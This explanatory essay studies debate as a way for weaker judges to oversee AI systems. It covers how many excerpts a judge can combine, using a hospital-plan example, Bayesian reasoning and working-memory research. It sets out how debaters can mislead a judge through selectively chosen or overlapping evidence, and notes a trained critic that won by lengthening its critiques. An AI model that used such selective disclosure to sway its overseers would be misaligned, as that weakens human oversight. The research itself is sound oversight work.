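# How many cited excerpts a judge can combine into one verdict

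## When does it take many excerpts to show a flaw?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too long for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, who decides which is right. The judge may be a person or another language model, and is usually less able or less informed than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, as a game in which the debaters take turns making short statements and only one can win. The method depends on their central claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They left this claim to be tested by experiment, and results so far are mixed, including those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

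Often the judge cannot read the whole artifact under dispute, which might be a novel, a codebase or a plan. Irving and colleagues anticipated questions about the whole internet and answers a hundred pages long, so they proposed letting the debaters show the judge small pieces. The pieces must be genuine because, as they point out, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever uncovers it. The judge therefore gets the debaters' arguments, which may be false, along with real excerpts that a debater chose from the artifact.

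*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports debates of this sort, in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was verbatim. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters who used their full quotation allowance showed the judge about 1.8% of an average story per round.

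Artifacts have since grown much larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude moved a large program to another programming language in 11 days. Sumner then had to decide whether to accept a change of more than a million lines. He relied on an existing test suite and on other copies of Claude, which looked for mistakes in the changed code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

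Debaters can also have little room for excerpts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model with a weaker judge. They name summaries of long documents and of coding agents' work among the tasks that most need such methods, but their experiments were on mathematics. They had to limit the critic, the debater who attacks a solution, to 150 words, because without a limit its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time. They concede that the limit also keeps the critic from saying enough.

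### Five flaws in a hospital plan

Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page project plan for a new hospital. One debater, the defender, argues that the plan is sound, and the other, the critic, argues that it is flawed. The judge has one afternoon and will see only the passages they quote.

On page 88 of the hospital plan, a table lists ward costs that add up to €41 million, but the line below it gives the total as €38 million. The critic only has to quote the table, because the judge can do the sum and nothing the defender quotes from the other 299 pages would change the result. Debate works very well for flaws like this. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's report on a model that finds faults in short pieces of code, mentions a harder kind among its limitations. Real bugs can spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and OpenAI had not investigated this case.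 A global flaw is a fault of the whole artifact that no single excerpt shows, and the hospital plan has four of them.

A joint contradiction is a flaw that appears only when the judge compares several excerpts with one another at once. In one example, three hospital departments have to move in, and both debaters agree that there are two moving weekends. A clause on page 31 bars surgery and maternity from moving on the same weekend because they share a lift. Page 148 has the same rule for maternity and radiology, which share a loading bay, and page 262 has it for radiology and surgery, which share technicians. A schedule can satisfy any two of these clauses but not all three, because the departments would then need three separate weekends.

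*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this pattern in general. It defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as a group of claims that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. The size of the smallest such group is the least number of excerpts the critic needs to prove the contradiction. This number has no upper limit. The paper shows that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that is inconsistent as a whole even though every pair is compatible. For example, if ten departments must all move in on different weekends and only nine weekends are available, the rules take 45 clauses, one for each pair of departments. A judge who overlooked any one of them would find a schedule that works. Splitting the clauses between two judges is also unsafe, because each may receive a half that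 is consistent.

The scanners are another problem. Eight passages bear on it:

1. The water company will move an old main on 31 May at the earliest (page 19).
2. Work on the foundations starts once the main has moved (page 47).
3. The foundations take four months (page 52).
4. The steel frame follows the foundations and takes two months (page 96).
5. The roof follows the frame (page 121).
6. Roofing needs dry weather above 5 °C, which the site lacks from December to March (page 170).
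7. The scanners cannot come until the roof is on (page 214).
8. The supplier's price for the scanners holds only if they arrive by 31 January (page 266).

So the hospital loses its price, though no page mentions the loss. This argument is a chain, which means every step must hold. The judge can take the steps in order and only has to remember a date from one to the next, so a chain is easier to keep in memory than its length suggests. But it is also fragile. If the defender can show that work on the north side may begin before the main has moved, the critic's other seven excerpts don't establish the flaw.

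The number of excerpts needed depends largely on whether the chain of reasoning is in the work being judged or in the accusation against it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the argument narrows until the judge has only a single inference to check. The proof itself is the chain, so one bad link invalidates it and one excerpt may be enough. In the hospital plan, the accusation is the chain, so the critic has to establish all eight links while the defender needs to refute only one.

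A flaw can also be an accumulation, which means it rests on many excerpts that are each weak evidence. For example, the critic suspects that the planners started with the budget and worked backwards to the costs. No page states this, but the total comes to 99.7% of the grant, the cost chapter is dated two days after the grant letter, the reserve for surprises shrinks from 10% in the early chapters to 3% in the late ones, and the price of concrete is below the supplier's own offer in the appendix. Suppose there are six more hints like these. Each has an innocent explanation, and a fair-minded judge wouldn't find a flaw based on any one of them, but all ten together look suspicious.

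Combining many hints into one verdict fits poorly with the debate rules that Irving and colleagues proposed. In their game, a debater normally wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, and this lets a short debate stand in for a long one. Under this rule, the defender would beat all ten hints by explaining just one of them, the date on the cost chapter. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. They added that this would need experiments, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

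The last complaint is that most of the plan's estimates are too low. This is a rate claim, a claim about how often something occurs in the artifact. Say there are 400 estimates. The critic quotes twelve that are far too low, and the defender answers with twelve that are about right. All 24 excerpts are genuine, but the judge has learned very little about the other 376 because each debater picked excerpts that supported their own side. Another dozen from each side would hardly help. The judge needs a count of the low estimates, or a sample that neither debater chose.

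### What the judge has to do with the excerpts

A judge who has the right excerpts can still fail to notice the words that matter, hold them in mind, relate them to one another, or weigh them correctly. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) draw part of this distinction for people who supervise AI agents on long tasks. They argue that noticing what an agent did is different from understanding its significance. The evidence for either is scattered across messages, tool results and half-finished files.

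Judges miss arguments that are on the screen in front of them more often than one might expect. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that their judges had got wrong and found that in 38% of them the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. A missing step in an argument is even harder to notice. Ought (2020), a research organisation, had judges assess claims about film reviews from short quotes and partial arguments. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points established that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but the reviewer cared about its artistic side. Judges overlooked this gap. The person arguing against the claim could answer only with quotations, and the review had no sentence that would show the gap.

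*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites older psychological research that found people struggle to detect contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart. Distance probably makes this harder because readers forget details. A judge might notice the clause on page 31 of the hospital plan, think it important, and two hours later remember only that it had something to do with surgery.

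A judge who has all three moving clauses on one sheet of paper has nothing to remember, but can still fail to relate them. Even a careful judge could easily compare each pair of clauses, find no conflict, and approve the plan without checking all three together. He et al. make the same criticism of automatic fact-checkers that test claims singly or in pairs.

A judge can see a quote, remember it and understand it, and still give it far too much weight. In another of Ought's cases, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotes in its favour called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Taken literally, these are decent evidence. Various remarks in the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults (one of the group is a college graduate), but they were hard to condense into a short quotation. More generally, Ought says that a claim that looks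 more than 60% likely from the quote alone can drop below 10% for someone who has the full text.

The four flaws require these abilities to different degrees. The moving clauses mostly test relating and the ten hints mostly test weighing, so a judge might handle a dozen excerpts of one kind and fail with three of another.

### Barnes on weak evidence in long texts

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the trouble with accumulation in a comment under Bowman's *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022). Sam Bowman's group had asked people to answer questions about a text of about 5,000 words under a time limit. Giving them arguments for and against each possible answer, with pointers to key quotes, did not make their answers more accurate. Barnes, who had held her own debates about a short story, did not expect debate to work robustly on such questions.

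The evidence may be spread across many quotes, each of which supplies only a little. The honest debater then needs a decent estimate of how strongly each quote supports the position, and has to split the case into two claims: that, say, ten quotes weakly support the position, and that their evidence is "additive rather than redundant".

The judge can count the quotes, but no single quote shows that they add up. In the hospital plan, several of the ten hints might share one mundane cause, such as an editor who revised the cost chapter in a hurry after the grant letter arrived. Those hints should then count for little more than one. A formula can make this adjustment, but it requires an estimate of how much the hints overlap. The remedy that Irving and colleagues proposed does not solve this problem, because a critic could state an honest confidence in each of the ten hints and still badly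 mislead the judge about their combined weight.

Barnes gave more weight to another difficulty. When human debaters disagree about whether a passage implies something it does not state, they often do not know why they read it as they do. They start with expectations about what such a text is likely to mean, which debate cannot really justify, and adjust them in response to style and word choice without being able to tell which words influenced them. An experienced cost engineer might finish the hospital plan quite sure that someone had worked backwards from the budget, yet be unable to name a page that shows it. The engineer may well be right, but a debater in that position has no excerpts to offer, so it would not help if the judge were willing to read any number of them.

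Barnes's comment draws on her practical experience but gives no success rates, and she guessed that Bowman's debates had failed for a different reason, their lack of depth. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that he strongly suspected debates of several turns could handle Bowman's questions, though they might have to get pretty complicated. Barnes was also writing about human debaters. A language model can reread a text with one passage deleted and see whether its conclusion changes, which a person who has already read the passage cannot do. This might identify the words that led the model to its reading, but the debater would still have to persuade the judge of how strongly those words support it when taken together.

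## How much should ten weak excerpts count together?

We can assess how well a judge combined ten excerpts only if we know what verdict the excerpts justified. Probability theory gives an answer if someone can put numbers on the evidence, and legal scholars have argued for decades over whether courts should use it. The definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of that debate, *Legal Probabilism* (2021).

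Prior odds compare the probability that the flaw exists with the probability that it doesn't, before the judge has seen any excerpts. Suppose planners work backwards from the budget in one hospital plan out of ten. The prior odds are then 1 to 9. An excerpt's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding it if the flaw exists, divided by the probability of finding it if the flaw doesn't exist. The judge multiplies the two to get the posterior odds:

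posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With several independent excerpts, the judge multiplies the prior odds by each excerpt's ratio. In the encyclopedia's example, a suspect's hair colour has a ratio of 40 and a DNA match has a ratio of 200. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1/1000 × 40 × 200 = 8, which means odds of 8 to 1 in favour of guilt, or a probability of 89%.

An excerpt can look very odd and still have a ratio of 1. At Barry George's murder trial in Britain, jurors heard that a particle of firearm residue was unlikely to turn up in his pocket if he had not fired the gun, but not how unlikely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which meant the particle did not favor either side, and George won his appeal. (The expert had switched between different pairs of hypotheses, so even that ratio is doubtful.) Similarly, a total cost of 99.7% of the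 grant is weak evidence if honest planners also tend to spend whatever they can get.

The Cultural Cognition Project's blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* reports that Alan Turing, who weighed evidence this way while breaking the Enigma code, thought 1.25 was about the smallest ratio a person could notice. He had only his codebreaking experience to go on, but if he was right, a hint with a ratio of 1.3 is barely perceptible. Yet if each of the critic's ten hints has that ratio and they are independent, together they multiply the odds of the flaw by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. That raises the odds from 1:9 to about 1.5:1, and the probability from 0.10 to 0.60.

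A judge who takes into account four of the ten excerpts multiplies the odds by 2.9 and reaches a probability of 0.24 that the plan is flawed. That judge would clear the plan, while a judge who took all ten into account would think it more likely flawed than not. The probability passes 0.5 with nine such excerpts and 0.95 with twenty. Some legal scholars propose 0.95 as the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

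### Hints that overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the hints are independent, meaning that once a judge knows whether the flaw exists, one hint doesn't make another more or less likely. Excerpts are sometimes worth more together than multiplying their ratios suggests. For example, each of the three moving clauses has a ratio of about 1, as does any pair, but all three together prove the contradiction.

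Judges more often make the opposite mistake with weak hints. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy adds no evidence. A different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would add some, though less than one with its own reporter.

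Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. If the sources' errors follow a normal distribution, and any two have the same correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

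independent ones. With ρ at 0.26, the ten hints are worth three. They multiply the odds by only 2.2, and the right verdict is about 0.20. More hints of the same kind barely help, because their worth can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.8 here. Even a critic who found a hundred of them could not honestly bring the judge above 0.24.

A correlation of 0.26 is similar to what researchers have measured in panels of language models that vote on which answer is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, made by giving each of five models two styles of prompt. The ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges even when they all agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 for nine models from seven families. That panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding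 more models with the same correlation could not have raised it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same quality.

These are correlated votes, but the same arithmetic applies to correlated passages. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In a debate, it is probably best to treat it as a rough discount on the excerpts' combined weight.

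Counting each source once prevents double counting but can discard evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built small artificial cases in which two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. They set the degree of dependence, so they could compute the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they are copies, and 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence. If six of the ten hints come from the hurried editor of the cost chapter, counting those six as one is right only if five of them add no information to the sixth.

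Shao and colleagues gave the same cases to language models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly, and telling them to count each source once made their answers worse when the reports were independent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies almost as three separate reports, and the instruction improved its answers in that case. But the prompts stated exactly how dependent the reports were. In a debate, nobody knows how dependent the reports are, and the two sides have reasons to misstate it in opposite directions.

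### Mistakes in a pile and mistakes in a chain

When a verdict combines many weak hints, one mistake moves it fairly little from the ideal. A judge who overlooks one of the ten independent hints reaches 0.54 instead of the ideal 0.60, and one who misreads a hint as favoring the defender reaches 0.48.

Many small mistakes partly cancel out. Each hint's weight can be measured by the logarithm of its ratio, because logarithms add where ratios multiply. If the judge typically misjudges each weight by half, too high as often as too low, the total is typically off by only about a sixth, and the verdict will fall between 0.50 and 0.70 roughly two times in three. If the judge overrates every weight by half, the errors don't cancel and the verdict is 0.85.

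Errors matter more in a chain, where every step must hold. If the judge assesses each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it assesses all ten steps correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These errors mostly favour the defender. The judge accepts a sound chain only 60% of the time, since one mistaken objection is enough to reject it, but rejects a chain with one broken step about 97% of the time, sometimes for the wrong reason.

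Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a judge can get right in a row, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out for language models carrying out long tasks. At 95% accuracy per step, a judge has a better than even chance of getting up to 13 steps all right, and at 99% this rises to 68 steps.

Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a baseline, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) stresses. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares this baseline with how AI agents perform on long sequences of software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-segment sequences, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from lenient grading, because a long sequence did not have to pass every intermediate check again, but some probably reflects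 the model's competence.

Errors can also cluster. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, models made a mistake on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of those that followed a mistake. For a given average accuracy, clustering leaves slightly more chains with no mistakes. At these rates, and if only the previous step matters, about 73% of ten-step chains would have no mistakes, compared with 72% if errors were independent and had the same average rate.

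All of this concerns models that perform steps themselves, and a judge checking someone else's steps may do better or worse. The judge must also consider whether the links are true. If eight links are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, there is a 66% chance that all of them are, but the parts of a coherent story usually support one another. In the hospital plan, a site diary that confirmed the date of the foundations would also make the date of the frame more believable.

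### Excerpts that a debater picked

The ratio of 1.3 applies only if nobody chose the hints for being suspicious, as when a judge names ten places in the plan beforehand and finds something odd at every one. It doesn't apply when a critic reads all 300 pages and quotes the ten oddest passages.

Suppose a sound plan of this length has about 20 suspicious-looking passages and a flawed one has about 40. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of scattered events, gives the chance of any particular number when the average is known. If the rules allow ten quotes, the critic can use all ten whenever the plan has at least ten such passages. A sound plan has that many 99.5% of the time and a flawed one practically always does. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.005, and the judge should stay at 10%. More quotes would change this, as long as the critic can show that many whenever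 they exist:

| Suspicious passages shown | Chance that a sound plan has at least this many | Chance that a flawed plan does | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 1.005 | 10% |
| 20 | 53% | over 99.9% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 25 | 16% | 99.6% | 6.4 | 41% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 96% | 44 | 83% |
| 35 | 0.15% | 81% | 540 | 98% |

The first ten quotes prove almost nothing, so a judge who gives them little weight may be reasoning well, even if the quotes are alarming. Thirty-five quotes nearly settle the matter, but that may be more than the judge can take in or the rules allow. In the debates that Michael and colleagues held, a debater could quote 250 characters per turn, so 35 passages of that length would have taken 35 turns.

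Suspicious passages are twice as common in flawed plans as in sound ones, but a judge who doubles the odds for each of ten quotes, multiplying them by 1,024, ignores the rest of the plan. For a complete count of n suspicious passages, the likelihood ratio in the Poisson model is 2ⁿ × e⁻²⁰. The factor e⁻²⁰, about 1 in 485 million, accounts for all the places where another suspicious passage could have appeared but didn't. Counts of 28 or fewer therefore favour the defender. If the judge knew that the critic's ten quotes were the only suspicious passages in the plan, they would be overwhelming evidence that it was sound.

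How much the ten quotes should count depends on what the judge knows about the passages the critic left out. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a sender who has a large set of genuine data and withholds the inconvenient parts until the rest looks like data from a better situation. This fails if the receiver knows how much data the sender has, because the receiver can tell that some is missing. Otherwise, the receiver has to be sceptical of everyone, which hurts honest senders who have little data and disclose all of it. The critic of a truly flawed plan is in a similar position to these honest senders if the rules allow only ten quotes.

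Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a related result for senders who can run extra experiments in private, as drug companies can after a medicine is approved. The problem arises only when the receiver is unsure how many extra experiments the sender could have run. If the receiver knows the number is five, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running five uninformative experiments and publishing them all.

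A critic with a lot of material also tends to choose excerpts that are less useful to the judge. In the model in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), a sender with many anecdotes sends practically the most extreme one, although the sender very probably also has a typical one from which the receiver could learn almost the whole truth. A receiver may even do better with an adviser who knows less but shares the receiver's aims.

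However, searching widely does not always weaken what the search finds. Lawyers have disputed this in cases where the police found a suspect by running crime-scene DNA through a database. John Puckett's profile was the only match among 338,000, and about one man in 1.1 million would match by chance. An expert for the defence multiplied the two figures and argued that the database had about a one in three chance of producing a false match. Critics reply that the question is whether Puckett left the traces, and that the search slightly strengthened the case against him by excluding everyone else in the database. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the critics' position more principled. Similarly, the wrong total on page 88 of the hospital plan is just as wrong if the plan's critic checked 200 tables to find it. Selection weakens the evidence when a sound plan would have given the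 critic just as much to choose from.

A judge with room for only a few quotes can get more from them by being strict about which ones count. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) considers a question with five equally important aspects, each favouring one of two sides, which gives 32 possible situations. The side with at least three aspects deserves to win. Debaters cannot lie, so three arguments from one debater would settle the matter, but the listener has time for only two. If the listener accepts any two arguments from one debater as enough to win, the verdict is wrong in 10 of the 32 situations.

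If the two arguments must either both concern aspects 1 to 3 or be aspects 4 and 5, the number of wrong verdicts falls to 4, because a debater who really has three aspects can always produce such a pair and many debaters who have only two can't. The best rule, which gives 3 wrong verdicts, lets one debater make an argument and the other answer it. Under that rule an answer may defeat one argument and fail against another, even though every aspect carries the same weight, because the listener learns from what a debater was unable to quote.

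### Ten innocent explanations

The defender will probably go through ten independent hints one at a time. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, any one of them raises the probability of the flaw from 10% to less than 13%, so the defender can truthfully tell the judge each time that, based on that hint alone, the plan is very probably sound. But all ten together raise the probability of the flaw to 60%.

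Suppose the defender offers an innocent explanation for each of ten hints, and each explanation is 80% probable. If the explanations are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the same hurried editor explains all ten hints, there is only one explanation, and the chance is 80%. If the editor explains six hints and the other four each need a separate, independent explanation, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The judge should therefore ask how many separate things have to be true for the defender's account to be true. A shared cause makes the hints redundant and also makes the innocent explanations more likely to be true together.

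The 11% doesn't mean that the flaw is 89% probable. One explanation might fail because of an ordinary typing error, and the judge still has to compare the innocent explanation with the guilty one. British jurors convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, the square of 1 in 8,543. An appeal court later reversed the conviction. The calculation treated the deaths as independent, ignoring genetic and environmental causes that two brothers would share. It also left out how rarely a mother kills two babies. Using rough figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the same doubtful assumption of independence, that chance is 1 in 100 million, so natural deaths are the more likely explanation even before correcting for shared causes.

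A defender can also cheat by proposing that the plan is sound and happens to contain these ten oddities. That explanation predicts every oddity perfectly, so none of them counts against it. The judge has to give this explanation low prior odds because it requires such an unlikely coincidence.

The defender may be able to answer all ten hints with one piece of evidence. Fenton and Neil's model of the Clark case, reproduced in the encyclopedia, starts with a 7.9% probability of guilt. Bruising and the absence of any sign of disease in the two boys raise it step by step to 70%. Later evidence that the first boy had been ill then lowers it to 0.5%. In the hospital plan, a detailed cost sheet dated a month before the grant letter might outweigh the critic's ten hints in much the same way.

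## How many excerpts can a person hold and relate at once?

To weigh ten excerpts together, a judge has to hold them all in mind. Psychologists use the term working memory for the small amount of information that a person can keep ready while thinking. In 1956 George Miller reviewed experiments on its limits and concluded that people can remember about seven items for a short time. Miller meant this now-famous number as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, as Nelson Cowan explains in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001). Miller was more interested in how people get around the limit by grouping items into chunks.

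Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person is using at the time. The string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters, but someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in it only has to remember four chunks.

Seven chunks is too high an estimate, because people in ordinary memory tests have time to group the items and rehearse them by repeating them silently. Someone who recalls eight items may have rehearsed five and held only the other three in attention. Cowan therefore collected experiments that make grouping and rehearsal difficult. In some, the experimenter shows a large array too briefly for people to rehearse it, or plays a spoken list while they attend to something else. In others, people repeat one word over and over, or have to remember the same few items in a new order each time.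 There is also indirect evidence. People become markedly slower and less accurate at some tasks once there are more than four items, and when they name everything they can think of in a category, such as fruit, the names come in bursts of about four. The estimates average three to five chunks, and individuals range from two to six.

Chen and Cowan tested whether the limit applies to chunks by teaching people pairs of words beforehand. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) summarises the results. When people could rehearse and had to recall the words in order, they did about as well with four pairs as with eight single words, as if the limit were on words. When they had to keep repeating an irrelevant word, they remembered about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs and regardless of the list's length.

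Excerpts are longer than words, but Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan think the limit of three or four probably also applies to larger groups that people remember only in part, such as unrelated sentences. People recalled about 80% of the words in each sentence. In the memory research, this is about the closest match to a judge working with a handful of quotations.

Their own experiments tested whether different kinds of information compete for the same space in memory. In the first, 61 people saw three items of one kind, such as colours, for a quarter of a second each. Sometimes shapes, symbols or positions in a grid followed, and at the end people reproduced everything in order. They remembered 2.6 of the first three items when nothing followed, 2.2 when three items of another kind followed, and 1.5 when nine did, where they remembered about 4.6 of all 12 items. Three more items of the same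 kind didn't clearly harm memory for the first three more than three of another kind did. A judge who has to remember dates, prices and departments probably can't rely on separate memory capacity for each.

### Slots, a shared resource and mixed-up clauses

Psychologists disagree about what kind of limit this is. One theory is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, each holding one chunk of any size. Another is that people divide a limited resource among everything they have in mind, so each new item weakens their memory of the rest. The number of items people can remember varies with the material, which is hard to explain with a fixed number of slots. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people could remember about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Supporters of the slot theory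 can reply that rehearsal inflates the figure for digits and that a shaded cube may take up more than one chunk. Cowan makes a similar point about nonsense words, which people may store as several syllables. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many current models allow for a finite number of chunks, but researchers still dispute how to define and measure the resource behind them.

If a judge has six excerpts, the slot theory predicts that the judge would keep about four and lose the other two. Under the shared-resource theory, the judge would keep a vaguer version of all six, and some detail would be lost with any number of excerpts.

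*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) offers an account that fits either theory. Oberauer distinguishes memory for items from memory for bindings, which are links such as the one between a word and its place in a list. In two experiments, each with 20 students in Zurich, he showed lists of two to eight words, with each word in its own frame on the screen. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and the students had to pick the word that had been there. The options could include other words from the list and new words.

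Students made more errors with longer lists, but nearly all the additional errors were words from the wrong frame. They seldom chose a word that had not been on the list, even in the experiment that reused the same 16 words. Oberauer analysed the answers with one model in which a person either has a binding or doesn't, and another in which memories vary continuously in strength. In both, longer lists clearly impaired memory for bindings but had no consistent effect on memory for the words. He accepts that long-term memory may have helped with the words, but still concludes that the limit of working memory applies to bindings.

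If he is right, a judge who has read the three clauses about moving in the hospital plan will probably remember that they concerned surgery, maternity, radiology, a lift, a loading bay and some technicians, but may mix up which of these went together. For example, the judge might remember the clause on page 262 as another one about maternity and radiology, when it was about radiology and surgery. It would then seem possible to move maternity on the first weekend and the other two departments on the second, and the judge would miss the contradiction.

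### How many variables fit into one thought

Remembering clauses is also different from working out what they imply together. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) illustrates the difference with the example of adding 79 and 86 mentally. Storing a partial result for later takes memory, but adding 9 and 6 requires a person to use both numbers at once. The paper proposes measuring a task's difficulty by its relational complexity, which is the number of interacting variables a person must consider at once in the hardest step when using the least demanding method available.

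For example, a diner's choice of restaurant may depend on how much money the diner has, which is a relation between two variables. The importance of the occasion may also matter, but more to diners with plenty of money, which makes it a relation between three. If hunger also makes people extravagant, but only when they are not really poor, there are four variables, and none has a fixed effect that the diner can work out separately. By contrast, counting the peas in a box takes many steps but has low relational complexity, because no single step relates many variables.

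In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the limit with statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a new ward layout shortens hospital stays for old patients but not for young ones. That is a two-way interaction between layout and age. If it occurs only in winter, the interaction is three-way, and if it occurs only in winter and only in large hospitals, it is four-way. They chose this material because people can't easily split it into smaller problems. Someone who looks at layout and age but ignores the season will misdescribe the three-way pattern.

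About 30 academics received bar graphs of interactions with incomplete descriptions, which they had to complete to match the graphs. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the experiment, reports that their confidence also fell. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

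The experiment was small and the problems were abstract, so four is a rough guide. How to count the variables is also debatable. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as a variable, which would make a four-way interaction a relation between five things, while Halford described it in 2005 as a four-dimensional task. The 1998 paper also describes the limit as soft and says that expertise and good methods make problems easier. But academics are probably better than most people at reading graphs, so an ordinary judge might reach the limit sooner.

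For joint contradictions, the limit on how much a judge can relate at once matters more than memory span, because a judge who remembers every clause still has to relate them. The number of excerpts is a poor measure of how hard they are to relate, since two long excerpts can involve five interacting variables and a dozen short ones may involve only two.

An overloaded judge may still give a verdict. Halford warned in the press release that people may simplify the task by leaving out some of its aspects, and so make the wrong decision. Overloaded judges might not realise they were overloaded. The academics' confidence fell along with their accuracy, which is encouraging, but in an earlier press release from the University of Queensland (1998) Halford said that people often recognise overload only afterwards.

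### Excerpts that stay on the page

Unlike the people in most memory experiments, a judge in a debate can reread the excerpts, which is a good objection to treating three or four chunks as the most excerpts a judge can use. Cowan excluded experiments that left the material in view, because people can then report what they have in mind and go back for more. Rereading also lets judges correct mistakes about which excerpt said what if they suspect an error and check, but a judge who confidently and wrongly remembers that page 262 was about maternity has no reason to look.

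But rereading doesn't reduce the number of variables the judge has to relate. The academics had the graphs to refer to and still failed on five-way interactions. Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, describe a simpler task of this kind. People see a grid of nine numbers with a rule displayed above it, and have to say whether the last digits in any row or column follow the rule. In earlier research, accuracy fell as the rule required people to combine more relations. The easiest rule is that the three digits are the same. The hardest is that they are all different, because people have to make three comparisons (first with second, second with third, and first with third) and combine the results. In one earlier study with a five-second limit, people ran out of time on 2.8% of trials with the easiest rule and 10%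 with the hardest. Most people would surely get these right with no time limit, but combining the comparisons made the task harder even though the material was only single digits in full view.

Extra time does let a person divide a problem into parts and take them in turn, which Halford, Wilson and Phillips call segmentation. This suits the case of the hospital's scanners, because each step in that chain relates about three variables and passes on only one, so the person doesn't have to relate all eight passages at once.

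The hardest part of a problem can be working out how to divide it. The 1998 paper gives a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if Friday is five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? Friday must be three days from today, so tomorrow is Wednesday. The arithmetic is trivial, but breaking the sentence into steps is hard. In a debate, the critic can divide the problem for the judge, as with the ordered list of scanner passages. The judge then depends on the critic not to leave anything out, and some problems, like the graphs, are very difficult to divide at all.

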